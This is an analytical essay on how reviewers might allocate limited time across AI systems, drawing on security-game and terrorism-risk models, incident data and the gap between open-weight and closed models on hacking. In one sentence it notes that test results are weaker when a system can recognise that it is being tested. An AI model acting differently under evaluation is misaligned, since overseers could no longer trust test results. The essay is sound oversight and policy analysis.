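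Suppose ten people in a population of 1,000 are each 100 times as risky as each of the other 990. Equal or proportional screening takes 1,000 checks on average, and square-root screening takes 597. But screeners who remember whom they have cleared can check each person once, starting with the riskiest, and need about 254.

Reviewers of AI systems keep records, so the square-root rule is wrong for a list of systems that don't change. They should do the most valuable review first, then the next most valuable. The rule fits better when new versions arrive so often, and change so much, that an old clearance is weak evidence about the current version. GPT-4o came close to this, with five major updates in a year.

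For example, a company might have one agent that it considers 100 times as risky as each of its 20 other products, all of which it updates constantly. If it can do 12 short reviews a year, proportional selection would give the agent about 10 and the other products 2 between them. The square-root rule would give the agent 4 and the others 8.

A change to the colour scheme leaves a system's old clearance almost fully valid, while a new base model may make it worthless. Most updates fall somewhere in between. Reviewers can lower a system's estimated risk after a clean review, then raise it again in proportion to how much the developer has changed the system since.

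Press also considers checks that sometimes miss the wrongdoer. If a check on person i succeeds with probability sᵢ, then qᵢ should be proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so people whose guilt is harder to detect need more checks. The earlier formula for the value of a review instead makes a system less attractive to review when the chance of finding its flaw is low, because the goal is different. Press's screeners continue until they find one wrongdoer, however long it takes, while an institute with a fixed number of weeks wants to prevent as much harm as it can.

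The institute may also face several flawed systems that differ in how much harm they could do. The square-root rule also depends on accurate probabilities, which Scientific American's *Face Value* describes as hard to get even for airport security. For AI reviewers, the rule is therefore useful mainly as a warning against spending nearly every repeat review on the same few systems.

### Why incident data is a weak check on the score

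Incidents should eventually show which systems reviewers wrongly passed over, but serious incidents are too rare to correct a score quickly. Suppose 2% of high-scoring systems and 1% of low-scoring ones cause a serious incident in a given year. Researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. They would also have to count a drug-dosing error and a break-in by a group of AI agents as the same kind of event. By the time they had enough cases, many of the systems would have changed.

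Unequal reporting can make a useless score look good. If high-scoring and low-scoring systems cause harm equally often, but 80% of incidents involving the closely watched high-scoring systems are reported and only 20% of those involving low-scoring systems are, the high-scoring systems will appear four times as dangerous.

A review can also change how many incidents get reported. Johnson and colleagues worried that an OSHA inspection might push employers to keep better injury records, which would make inspections look less effective than they are. When they left out workplaces that OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated benefit of inspections rose slightly. An AI developer that installs better monitoring after a review may also report more incidents than an unreviewed one.

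In late 2026, the main legal duties to report AI incidents come from the EU and California. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The United States appears to have no general federal duty of this kind.

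Both duties apply to developers of the most powerful models. A company that builds a hospital assistant on somebody else's model has no duty to report a wrong dose under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, though rules on medical devices may apply. California's definition of an incident is also narrow, covering events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries from 2027, so outside researchers won't be able to match an incident to a system's risk score. Neither law makes developers publish how much people use each system, which researchers would need to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

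Institutes can collect better data themselves. When they decide whether to review a system, they can save its score, the facts behind it and their estimate of the chance of a serious problem. If the system later causes harm, they can check whether they recorded a fact wrongly, left out a factor or gave one too little weight. They can then check a random sample of similar systems for the same weakness before changing the score for all of them.

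When the numbers are small, each result should change the estimate only a little. Suppose reviewers think that 2% of low-ranked systems have a serious problem, and give that estimate the same weight as finding one problem in 50 earlier reviews. If they then find one problem in ten random reviews, the combined estimate is two in 60, or 3.3%. If they find none, it is one in 60, or 1.7%. Because AI systems change quickly, reviewers should also give old results less weight each year, so that good results from 2024 don't outweigh a bad one from last month.

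## Why deliberate misuse calls for a different allocation than accidents

Reviewing one system doesn't make an accident in another more likely, but it may lead an attacker to target the other instead. Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning with limited resources, have studied how this changes the best use of a security budget. Most of them were writing about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so applying their results to AI requires further assumptions about how attackers choose between systems.

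### Concentrating and spreading

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares a defender who faces chance with one who faces an opponent. In its model, each unit of money or effort spent at a site reduces the possible damage there at a constant rate. A defender facing chance does best by concentrating on the sites where each unit achieves most, while one facing an opponent does better by spreading the budget to lower the worst damage still possible at any site.

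Suppose a serious failure would cause a loss of 100 in System J and 80 in System K. Reviewers have ten weeks, and each week they spend on a system cuts its possible loss by 5.

If the failure is an accident, with a 70% chance of happening in J and a 30% chance in K, each week spent on J lowers the expected loss by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, while each week spent on K lowers it by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. All ten weeks should therefore go to J. The loss is then 50 if the failure happens in J and 80 if it happens in K, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59.

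Now suppose an attacker picks the system with the larger remaining loss. If the reviewers spend all ten weeks on J, the attacker chooses K and causes a loss of 80. The reviewers should instead spend the first four weeks on J, which lowers its loss to 80, the same as K's. They should then divide the other six weeks equally, which lowers both losses to 65.

| Weeks on J and K | Remaining losses | Expected loss from an accident | Loss from an attack |
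|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 50 and 80 | 59 | 80 |
| 7 and 3 | 65 and 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 5.6 and 4.4 | 72 and 58 | 68 | 72 |

Splitting the ten weeks into 5.6 and 4.4, in proportion to the original losses of 100 and 80, does worse than the 7–3 split against both accidents and attacks. Golany and colleagues find that proportional allocation, though common in practice, isn't the best policy for either kind of threat.

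Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the general formula for a defender with one kind of resource facing an opponent:

x = (b − θ) / a

Here x is the amount a site receives, b is its unprotected loss, a is how much each unit reduces that loss, and θ is the level to which the defender lowers the largest losses. A site whose loss is already below θ receives nothing. In the example, (100 − θ)/5 + (80 − θ)/5 must equal the ten available weeks, so θ is 65.

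Spreading review time in this way can still leave some systems with none. A third system with a possible loss of 60 would get no time, because the attacker would still prefer J or K. It would get some only if the reviewers had more than 12 weeks.

Bier (2005) makes a similar criticism of American security grants in *Choosing What to Protect*. Congress had guaranteed each state 0.75% of the money for terrorism preparedness, so about 40% of the total was split equally among the states, regardless of risk. A separate programme for the highest-risk cities grew from seven to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county of Washington State complained, "We're getting stuff we won't use," and said the equipment could have gone to Seattle.

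The 7–3 split is also the best plan if the attacker can't see what the reviewers have done. In Golany and colleagues' 2012 model, each side chooses without knowing the other's decision. The attacker's best strategy in the example is then to attack J or K with equal probability, so a week of review lowers the expected loss by 2.5 wherever the reviewers spend it. Concentrating on J would not reduce the expected loss any further, and an attacker who guessed that the reviewers had done this could cause a loss of 80.

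However, the contrast between concentrating and spreading assumes that every week of review achieves as much as the one before. Suppose the first five weeks on a system cut its loss by 5 each and later weeks cut it by only 2. Against accidents, a sixth week on J cuts the expected loss by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 from a week on K, so the reviewers should spend five weeks on each. Against an attacker, the best plan in whole weeks is eight on J and two on K, which leaves losses of 69 and 70, so here the reviewers should concentrate more against an attacker than against accidents. More generally, they should compare how much the next week on each system would cut the expected loss when the threat is an accident, and compare the systems' remaining losses when it is an attacker.

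A defender with several kinds of resource may also have to rearrange them as the budget grows. In an example from the 2012 paper, two sites have possible losses of 2 and 1. Suppose the resources are guards and cameras. A guard cuts the loss by 1 at the larger site or 0.6 at the smaller one, and a camera cuts it by 0.8 or 0.2. A defender with only one guard should place the guard at the larger site. If two cameras arrive, both should go to the larger site and the guard should move to the smaller one, which leaves a loss of 0.4 at each. Keeping the guard at the larger site would leave a loss of at least 0.68 at one or both sites.

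*Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* applies the same comparison to buildings with several layers of protection, using data on school shootings. The defender invests more in the outer layers when the threat is random, but against a strategic attacker divides resources so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one layer to another.

### When the attacker wants something else

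The example assumes that the attacker wants to cause the defender the greatest possible loss. Bier considers this unrealistic, because attackers may prefer a famous target such as the Statue of Liberty even if destroying it would kill fewer people. In her model, the attacker can see the defences, but the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each target.

Suppose the attacker counts every unit of loss in K double, perhaps because K is better known. If the reviewers know this, they can spend three weeks on J and seven on K, which leaves losses of 85 and 45. The attacker values K at 90 and J at 85, so attacks K, and the loss is 45 rather than the 65 under the 7–3 split. But if the reviewers are wrong and the attacker wants the largest loss, the attacker will choose J and the loss will be 85. The 7–3 split limits the loss to 65 whatever the attacker wants.

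Reviewers can also protect a target too well. Suppose the reviewers who chose the 3–7 plan get two more weeks that they can spend only on K. Using them would lower K's loss to 35, which the attacker counts as 70, so the attacker would switch to J and cause a loss of 85. The reviewers would do better to leave the extra weeks unused. Bier finds that this can happen with any asset, however important, if its protection exceeds that of other assets by too much.

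Uncertainty about the attacker's goals is a reason to hedge. As Bier points out, nobody would spend the entire American security budget on defence against smallpox, however deadly an attack might be. Terrorists may be unable to get the virus, or may fear starting an epidemic in their own communities.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Many security agencies rank targets using a simpler formula:

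Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm a successful attack would cause. If a power station has a 10% chance of being attacked in a year, an attack would have a 50% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cost $200 million, the risk is $10 million a year. This is the usual calculation of expected harm, with the probability split into two parts.

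*Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) builds a complete method around these three quantities, ending with a comparison of costs and benefits. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, finds that the field mostly defines risk using this formula.

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008), Tony Cox, who also criticised risk matrices, questions whether the formula is a good guide to spending. One problem is that the three factors may be related. Suppose a warehouse has guards half the time. Attacks succeed 10% of the time when the guards are there and 90% when they aren't, so the warehouse's average vulnerability is 50%. A second warehouse always has a vulnerability of 70%. If both hold the same goods and each has a 20% chance of being attacked, the averages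 imply a 10% chance of a successful attack on the first and 14% on the second, so the second seems to be at greater risk. But if thieves watch the first warehouse and strike only when the guards are away, its chance of a successful attack is actually 18%.

An analyst who knew the thieves' habits would enter 90% instead of 50% and get the right answer. The formula therefore works in this case, but only if somebody figures out how the attacker decides when to strike.

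An attacker's patience matters for the same reason. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Suppose that chance changes every day and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%. An attacker who waits for at least 50% succeeds 75% of the time and strikes on the second day on average. One who waits for at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time and strikes on the tenth day on average. The target is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't determine which success rate to use by inspecting it.

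### Rankings that change what attackers do

An attacker may also learn what the defender's analysts have concluded. Brown and Cox imagine that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too hard, which leaves the middle one. The attacker's response makes the ranking wrong, because the two attacks rated most likely now have no chance of happening.

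A ranking can also cause the attack it predicts. Suppose an inexperienced attacker doesn't know which attack would work and copies whichever one experts rank as most likely to succeed. The experts will appear to have predicted the attack correctly, but a list in random order would have been just as accurate, because the attacker would have copied whatever was at the top.

Both stories are extreme, since real attackers seldom have the defender's list and probably wouldn't follow such simple rules. They are still useful counterexamples because the experts could have produced the same ranking in both cases, so nobody can tell how accurate it is without knowing who will read it and how they will use it.

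Even past attacks can mislead a defender who doesn't know how attackers choose. Brown and Cox give an invented record of two types of attack:

| | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier than type A for both elite and ordinary attackers, but it has a lower overall success rate because mostly ordinary attackers have tried it. A defender who sees only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against type A, which seems about four times as likely to succeed.

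If better defences against type A pushed every attacker towards type B, and the success rates for each group stayed the same, about 49% of attacks would succeed, compared with 29% for both types together now. A defender relying on the totals would have expected 11%. The 91% rests on only 11 attacks, so a careful analyst would be suspicious of it, but an analyst who had never separated the two groups wouldn't know there was anything to investigate.

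### What the attacker learns before acting

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker chooses between two attacks, A and B, perhaps on two port cities. At first, both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

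The attacker wants the highest chance of success, so B looks like the obvious target, and the defender seems to do best by using all its resources to protect B.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that the research shows it would, and the attacker goes ahead with B. There is a 40% chance that the research shows it wouldn't, and the attacker tries A instead, with a 30% chance of success. Protecting only B saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Protecting both saves

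0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

A defender who protects only B is right that B is the likelier target, but leaves A exposed if the attacker changes plans.

The best choice depends on how much the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox also consider research that can change the chance of a successful attack only to 40% or 80% for B and 25% or 35% for A. B is the better target in every case, so the attacker chooses it and the defender should protect only B. Such weak research has no value to either side because it can't change what they do.

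The table gives the expected number of deaths under three assumptions. In the last one, the attacker can find out whether each attack would work and chooses A if both would.

| What the attacker can find out | No defence | Protect B heavily | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

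Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn. The defender lists the possible situations and chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Protecting both ports leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, while protecting only B can lead to 342,000.

They also argue that better information can make an attacker less dangerous, but in this example it does the opposite, so the defender should want the attacker to know less. An attacker who researches both options finds 28% of the time that neither would work, and gives up. This reduces the number of attacks, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. The expected number of deaths without defences is therefore 720,000, compared with 600,000 from an attacker who learns nothing.

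### The case for estimating attack probabilities anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to a defence of probabilistic risk analysis, a method that engineers developed for accidents in systems such as nuclear reactors. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had used it in a 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. In a 2008 review, the National Academies found mathematical and statistical mistakes in the assessment, questioned how it represented terrorists' behaviour, and advised DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

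Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) answered the critics in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, arguing that expected harm is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They said that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from a natural disaster or an engineering failure in this respect.

There is a good argument for this position. A probability describes the analyst's uncertainty, so it doesn't require attackers to behave randomly. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker will learn can still estimate the chance of each possible discovery and work out what the attacker would do next. Brown and Cox did this when they calculated that protecting both ports would save 576,000 lives. The mistake in their example was assuming that the attacker would certainly choose B, which a good probabilistic analyst wouldn't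 have done.

Probabilities also help the defender decide how much to hedge. Suppose the attacker either learns nothing more or finds out whether B would work. Protecting both ports leads to fewer expected deaths than protecting B alone only if the attacker has more than a 62.5% chance of finding out. If that chance is 10%, protecting only B leads to 72,000 expected deaths and protecting both leads to about 122,000. A defender using robust optimisation would still protect both, because the method doesn't account for how likely each situation is.

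Planning for the worst case can also be expensive. According to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, the United States spent more than a trillion extra dollars on domestic security over the decade after 2001, while officials focused on worst cases and neglected how likely they were. The paper concludes that the extra spending was excessive, even under assumptions chosen to favour it.

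In a letter about Brown and Cox's article, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't prove that another method would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They also said, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. But it doesn't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice.

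The two sides also disagree about how well experts can predict attacks. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts, which they interpret as showing that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell points to a US military project for predicting crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation that found a simple model could come close to this target largely by assuming that present conditions would continue. Such a model is right most of the time because most countries stay at peace or at war from one period to the next, but it misses the start and end of every conflict.

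This is a serious problem for anyone who puts an expert's guess straight into the formula. It is a weaker argument against using probabilities at all, because robust optimisation also requires judgement about which situations to include. For example, if the defender left out the possibility that the attacker can research B, the recommendation would change from protecting both ports to protecting only B.

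Ezell and colleagues are right that defenders can't avoid estimating probabilities, but Brown and Cox have the stronger argument about how to use them. Analysts shouldn't hold the probability of an attack on a target fixed while comparing defences, because the defences may change which target the attacker chooses. They can instead estimate that probability separately for each plan, then check how the plan would do if the estimate were badly wrong. Neither side presents evidence that its method has prevented more attacks than the other's. Such evidence would be hard to collect because attacks are rare and defenders often can't tell which ones they have deterred.

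### One budget for attacks and disasters

Most governments have to protect people from both attackers and accidents with the same money. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model a defender who divides resources between the two. Their attacker chooses how much effort to make as well as where to attack. In one of their examples, the probability of damage at a single target is

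P = e / (10 × (e + d + 1))

where e is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's investment. If the attacker values success at u and each unit of effort costs 1, the best level of effort is

e = √(u × (d + 1) / 10) − (d + 1)

as long as this is above zero.

Suppose u is 500. With no defence, the attacker makes an effort of about 6.1 and has an 8.6% chance of causing damage. If the defender invests 11.5, the attacker doubles their effort to 12.5 to make up for it, and the chance falls to 5.0%. A defender who expected the attacker's effort to stay the same would have predicted 3.3%. Further investment makes the attacker reduce their effort, but the defender has to invest 49 before the attacker gives up.

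A less determined attacker, with u at 25, always responds to more defence with less effort, and an investment of 1.5 is enough to deter the attack completely. Reviewers or police officers who don't know how much an attacker wants to succeed may therefore overestimate or underestimate the value of their protection.

Spending on protection against natural disasters has a more predictable effect than spending on security, because attackers can respond to stronger defenses by trying harder. Zhuang and Bier's rule is to divide the budget so that the last unit spent on each threat brings the same benefit, after allowing for the attacker's response. For example, if another $1 million of security would prevent $3 million in damage at the attacker's current level of effort, but extra effort by the attacker would cause $1.5 million of that damage anyway, the benefit is only $1.5 million. A $1 million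 flood barrier that prevents $2 million in damage is a better use of the money.

Other targets can change how a defender should protect a given one. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with one target spends one unit protecting it, all against attack. Zhuang and Bier then add a second target that the attacker values 30 times as highly. The attacker loses interest in the first target, so the defender now spends 0.4 units protecting the first against natural disasters and 0.5 units protecting the second against attack.

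Zhuang and Bier conclude that protecting many separate targets against attack becomes less worthwhile as the number of targets grows, because the attacker can move between them. They suggest that DHS may have put too much emphasis on terrorism compared with natural disasters. But they intend their results as general guidance and don't recommend using the formulas to set real budgets, since the necessary numbers are hard to estimate. They also assume that the attacker and defender each know how much the other values every target.

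The earlier example of Systems J and K shows how a shared budget might work. Suppose one harmful event will happen, and it could be either an accident or an attack by someone who picks the larger remaining loss. If the chance of an attack is t, spending all ten weeks on J gives an expected loss of

59 × (1 − t) + 80 × t = 59 + 21t

The 7–3 split gives 65 in either case, so it is better when t is above about 29%. To make this choice, reviewers only need to know whether the chance of an attack is above or below that threshold.

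Zhuang and Bier also find that a defender usually does at least as well by showing the defences to the attacker as by hiding them. In their example with the less determined attacker, visible protection can prevent an attack that would happen if neither side could see what the other had done. Bier reaches a similar conclusion about making the allocation public. These findings are compatible with Brown and Cox's warning about rankings that attackers can use, because visible defences can deter an attacker who would otherwise underestimate them, while a list of remaining weaknesses saves the attacker from having to search for them.

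Some measures protect many targets at once, which avoids the problem of attackers moving to another target. Zhuang and Bier say that their doubts about strengthening many individual sites don't apply to intelligence work or border security. If police arrest a gang before it chooses a warehouse to rob, they protect every warehouse it might have chosen. Other measures help against both attacks and accidents. A hospital's emergency generator keeps the lights on whether a storm or a saboteur cuts the power.

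## How attackers' choices affect the review of AI systems

Attackers in the terrorism models choose between targets, but people who misuse AI also choose between tools. A fraudster can try several chatbots, download an open-weight model or work without AI, and the victims may never have used any of these systems. Reviewers who rely on a risk factor that predicts accidents well can therefore misjudge the risk of misuse.

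### Signals that hold up and signals that shift

Capability is the most dependable signal, because an attacker's choice of system doesn't change what the system can do. A model that can break into a company network can do it for anyone who gets hold of it. Test results can be less informative when a system is able to recognise the test, but this makes capability harder to measure whoever causes the harm. Attackers' choices don't affect how useful training compute is as a rough guide to capability.

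A system's capability matters less when attackers can choose other systems that have it. If ten other models available to the same people can break into the same network, an eleventh adds little risk. Novelty therefore matters more for misuse than it first appears, because attackers can't yet get a new capability anywhere else.

Ease of access also remains useful for deciding which systems to review. It depends on the price, identity checks, the skill a user needs and whether the developer has published the weights. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider whether a model would attract less skilled attackers and whether it would let existing attackers strike more often. They suggest sorting attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. A state may be able to steal a restricted model or build its own, so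 restricting access works best against hobbyists.

A product's own tools and intended use are weaker signals of the risk of misuse than of the risk of accidents. Someone who downloads a model meant to recommend films can connect it to other tools and use it for something else.

Records of past misuse can mislead reviewers. Suppose criminals used Assistant A for 80 of last year's 100 known AI scams and Assistant B for the other 20. A's developer then tightens its safeguards, and most of the criminals move to B. Reviewers who rank the two by last year's record will assign their experts to A, even though most of the criminals now use B. A new system has no record to rank. Murray and colleagues decided against using incident reports to estimate how much a model adds to risk, partly because reports on old models may be of little use for predicting the effects of new ones.

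The current user base is no better, because an attacker can open an account with even the least popular product tomorrow.

A safeguard can suddenly become weaker for every user once somebody finds and shares a way around it, while the developer's form still describes it as strong. The problem is permanent for open-weight models because anyone can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers also can't monitor or ban the users of a model that runs on private computers. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests of recent open-weight models. Reviewers should therefore assess an open-weight model's misuse risk as if it had no safeguards. The safeguards still reduce accidents among ordinary users, who have no reason to remove them.

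### Displacement between AI systems

Strengthening one system's safeguards prevents less misuse if attackers can switch to another. Suppose 100 criminals use System A and 20 succeed. After an intensive review, the developer improves the safeguards so that only 5 would succeed if they all kept using A. How much misuse this prevents depends on what else the criminals can use.

| Alternative to System A | Successful attacks after the review | Attacks averted |
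|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 |
| A weaker system with a 12% success rate, open to all 100 | 12 | 8 |
| An equally capable system, open to 50 of them | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| An equally capable system, open to all 100 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the review found a real flaw and the developer fixed it, but the number of victims stayed the same. Judging by A's own records, the review would look like a great success, because successful attacks using A would fall from 20 to none.

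Reviewers can estimate the harm that attackers would do with the best system otherwise available to them, then count only the harm above that level. A closed model that only equals the best open-weight model then becomes a lower priority for review, at least for misuse by people able to run the open one. A closed model far ahead of every open one becomes a higher priority. So does an open-weight model that would be the strongest yet, because its release would give every attacker a better alternative.

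The American review of models' hacking abilities doesn't follow this logic, because it exempts open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the argument for openness. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who helped develop Murray and colleagues' method, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

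Both could be right about different victims. A technology company with its own security engineers can use an open model as soon as it appears, while a hospital may need months to update its equipment.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Safeguards on a closed model stay useful for longer when an equally capable open model takes longer to appear. If the safeguards averted 15 attacks a year and such an open model appeared after six months, they would avert about seven or eight attacks in total, assuming all attackers then switched to the open model.

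Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates the gap between open-weight models and the leading models with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model at that time was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test was lenient towards open models, because it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of simulated comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

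AISI measured hacking ability alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a much longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI treats the longer simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

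Other estimates are similar. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that put open models about 5.7 months behind the best models. The study also found that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. In October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model, the gap on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities was six to seven months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

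### What the gap doesn't show

These figures are averages over particular tests and periods, and the next open model may be closer or further behind. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April. One early result suggests that they hadn't by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, performed significantly below the latest closed models.

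The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that benchmark alone, the gap appears to have closed. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models may work harder to improve their scores on public tests. Its index also leaves out unreleased closed models, so the true gap may be larger still.

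However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Its simulated networks also had no defenders, so the tests didn't measure how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company. AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so reviewers can't assume that open models are also four to seven months behind in biology.

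Measuring the gap between models in months also leaves out cost. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could therefore run the open model about 71 times for the price of one run with the closed model. The extra attempts help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

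Most importantly, a model can be half a year behind and still be good enough for some crimes, so the gap doesn't show whether the older level of ability was already dangerous. In tests that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Capability tests also don't show how many attackers would switch from closed models to open ones. Some lack the skill to run a model themselves, and others already prefer open models because no company monitors how they use them. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This single case shows that some attackers use such tools, but not how common this is or whether these attackers had considered a closed model.

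AISI sees the gap mainly as time for defenders to prepare, which seems the most sensible way to use it. A review that keeps a dangerous closed model from the public for six months is worth much more if hospitals and software companies spend those months fixing their systems. Developers of open models also seem able to create some of this time. In August, Z.ai was giving access to GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

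### Secret criteria and published ones

If attackers and developers can respond to the rules for choosing systems, keeping those rules secret may seem safest. The United States has classified the benchmark and threshold used under Executive Order 14409. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking on 13 October which models the framework covered.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also prevents a developer from training a model to do well or badly on the test or aiming for a score just below the threshold.

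The first argument against secrecy is that it could hide errors. If the threshold were too high to catch a dangerous model, or officials applied it more strictly to one company than another, the people best placed to notice might never find out. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. This would be a less serious problem if outsiders could read the standard. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

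Developers also need to know about a review early enough to allow for it in their launch schedules. A company that learns of a 30-day review a week before launch has to delay or press officials to hurry. Large companies are better placed to plan. Stan reports that only the big companies have read the rules and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the criteria that trigger a review and keeping the tests classified. The government would state which kinds of capability lead to a review, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA's director decides. A developer should then be able to predict, before training is finished, whether its model will face a review. De Mooy points to American export controls, for which the government has for decades published limits, such as the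 length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

This is a good compromise because the threshold and the tests are useful to different people. The threshold, the level at which the NSA designates a model, matters mainly to developers. A criminal choosing between chatbots cares what each one can do and would learn little from the threshold. The tests could help a hostile state, so the case for classifying them is stronger.

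The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, but developers can disagree about whether a model has "advanced" hacking abilities. A published trigger would need either a public test, which stronger models may soon all pass, or a written description, which developers could dispute. Training compute would avoid both problems, but De Mooy, like Heim and Koessler, would use it only as a first screen. She would combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes to the model, and the developer's release plans.

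A published threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just under it. Reviewers can respond by examining some models below the threshold and moving it when the results justify a change. Suppose 40 models appear in a year, 12 meet the threshold, and officials also run the classified test on 10 of the other 28. If the test finds that one of those 10 is dangerous, the threshold needs to change. The government could publish these totals without revealing the tests or naming the model.

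De Mooy asks for similar openness about results, with annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She also wants written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and automatic release of any model whose review misses its deadline, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Automatic release would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let a model through if officials were too short of staff to finish its review in time.

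The government also decides which "trusted partners" get early access to a reviewed model. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with access and finds no published criteria for joining them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Such criteria would help reviewers use the gap between open and closed models, because defenders can't prepare with a model they aren't allowed to use.

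### What unpredictable selection adds

Security games are mathematical models in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses how to use them, and an attacker watches the defender before acting. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program based on these models, called ARMOR, to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols.

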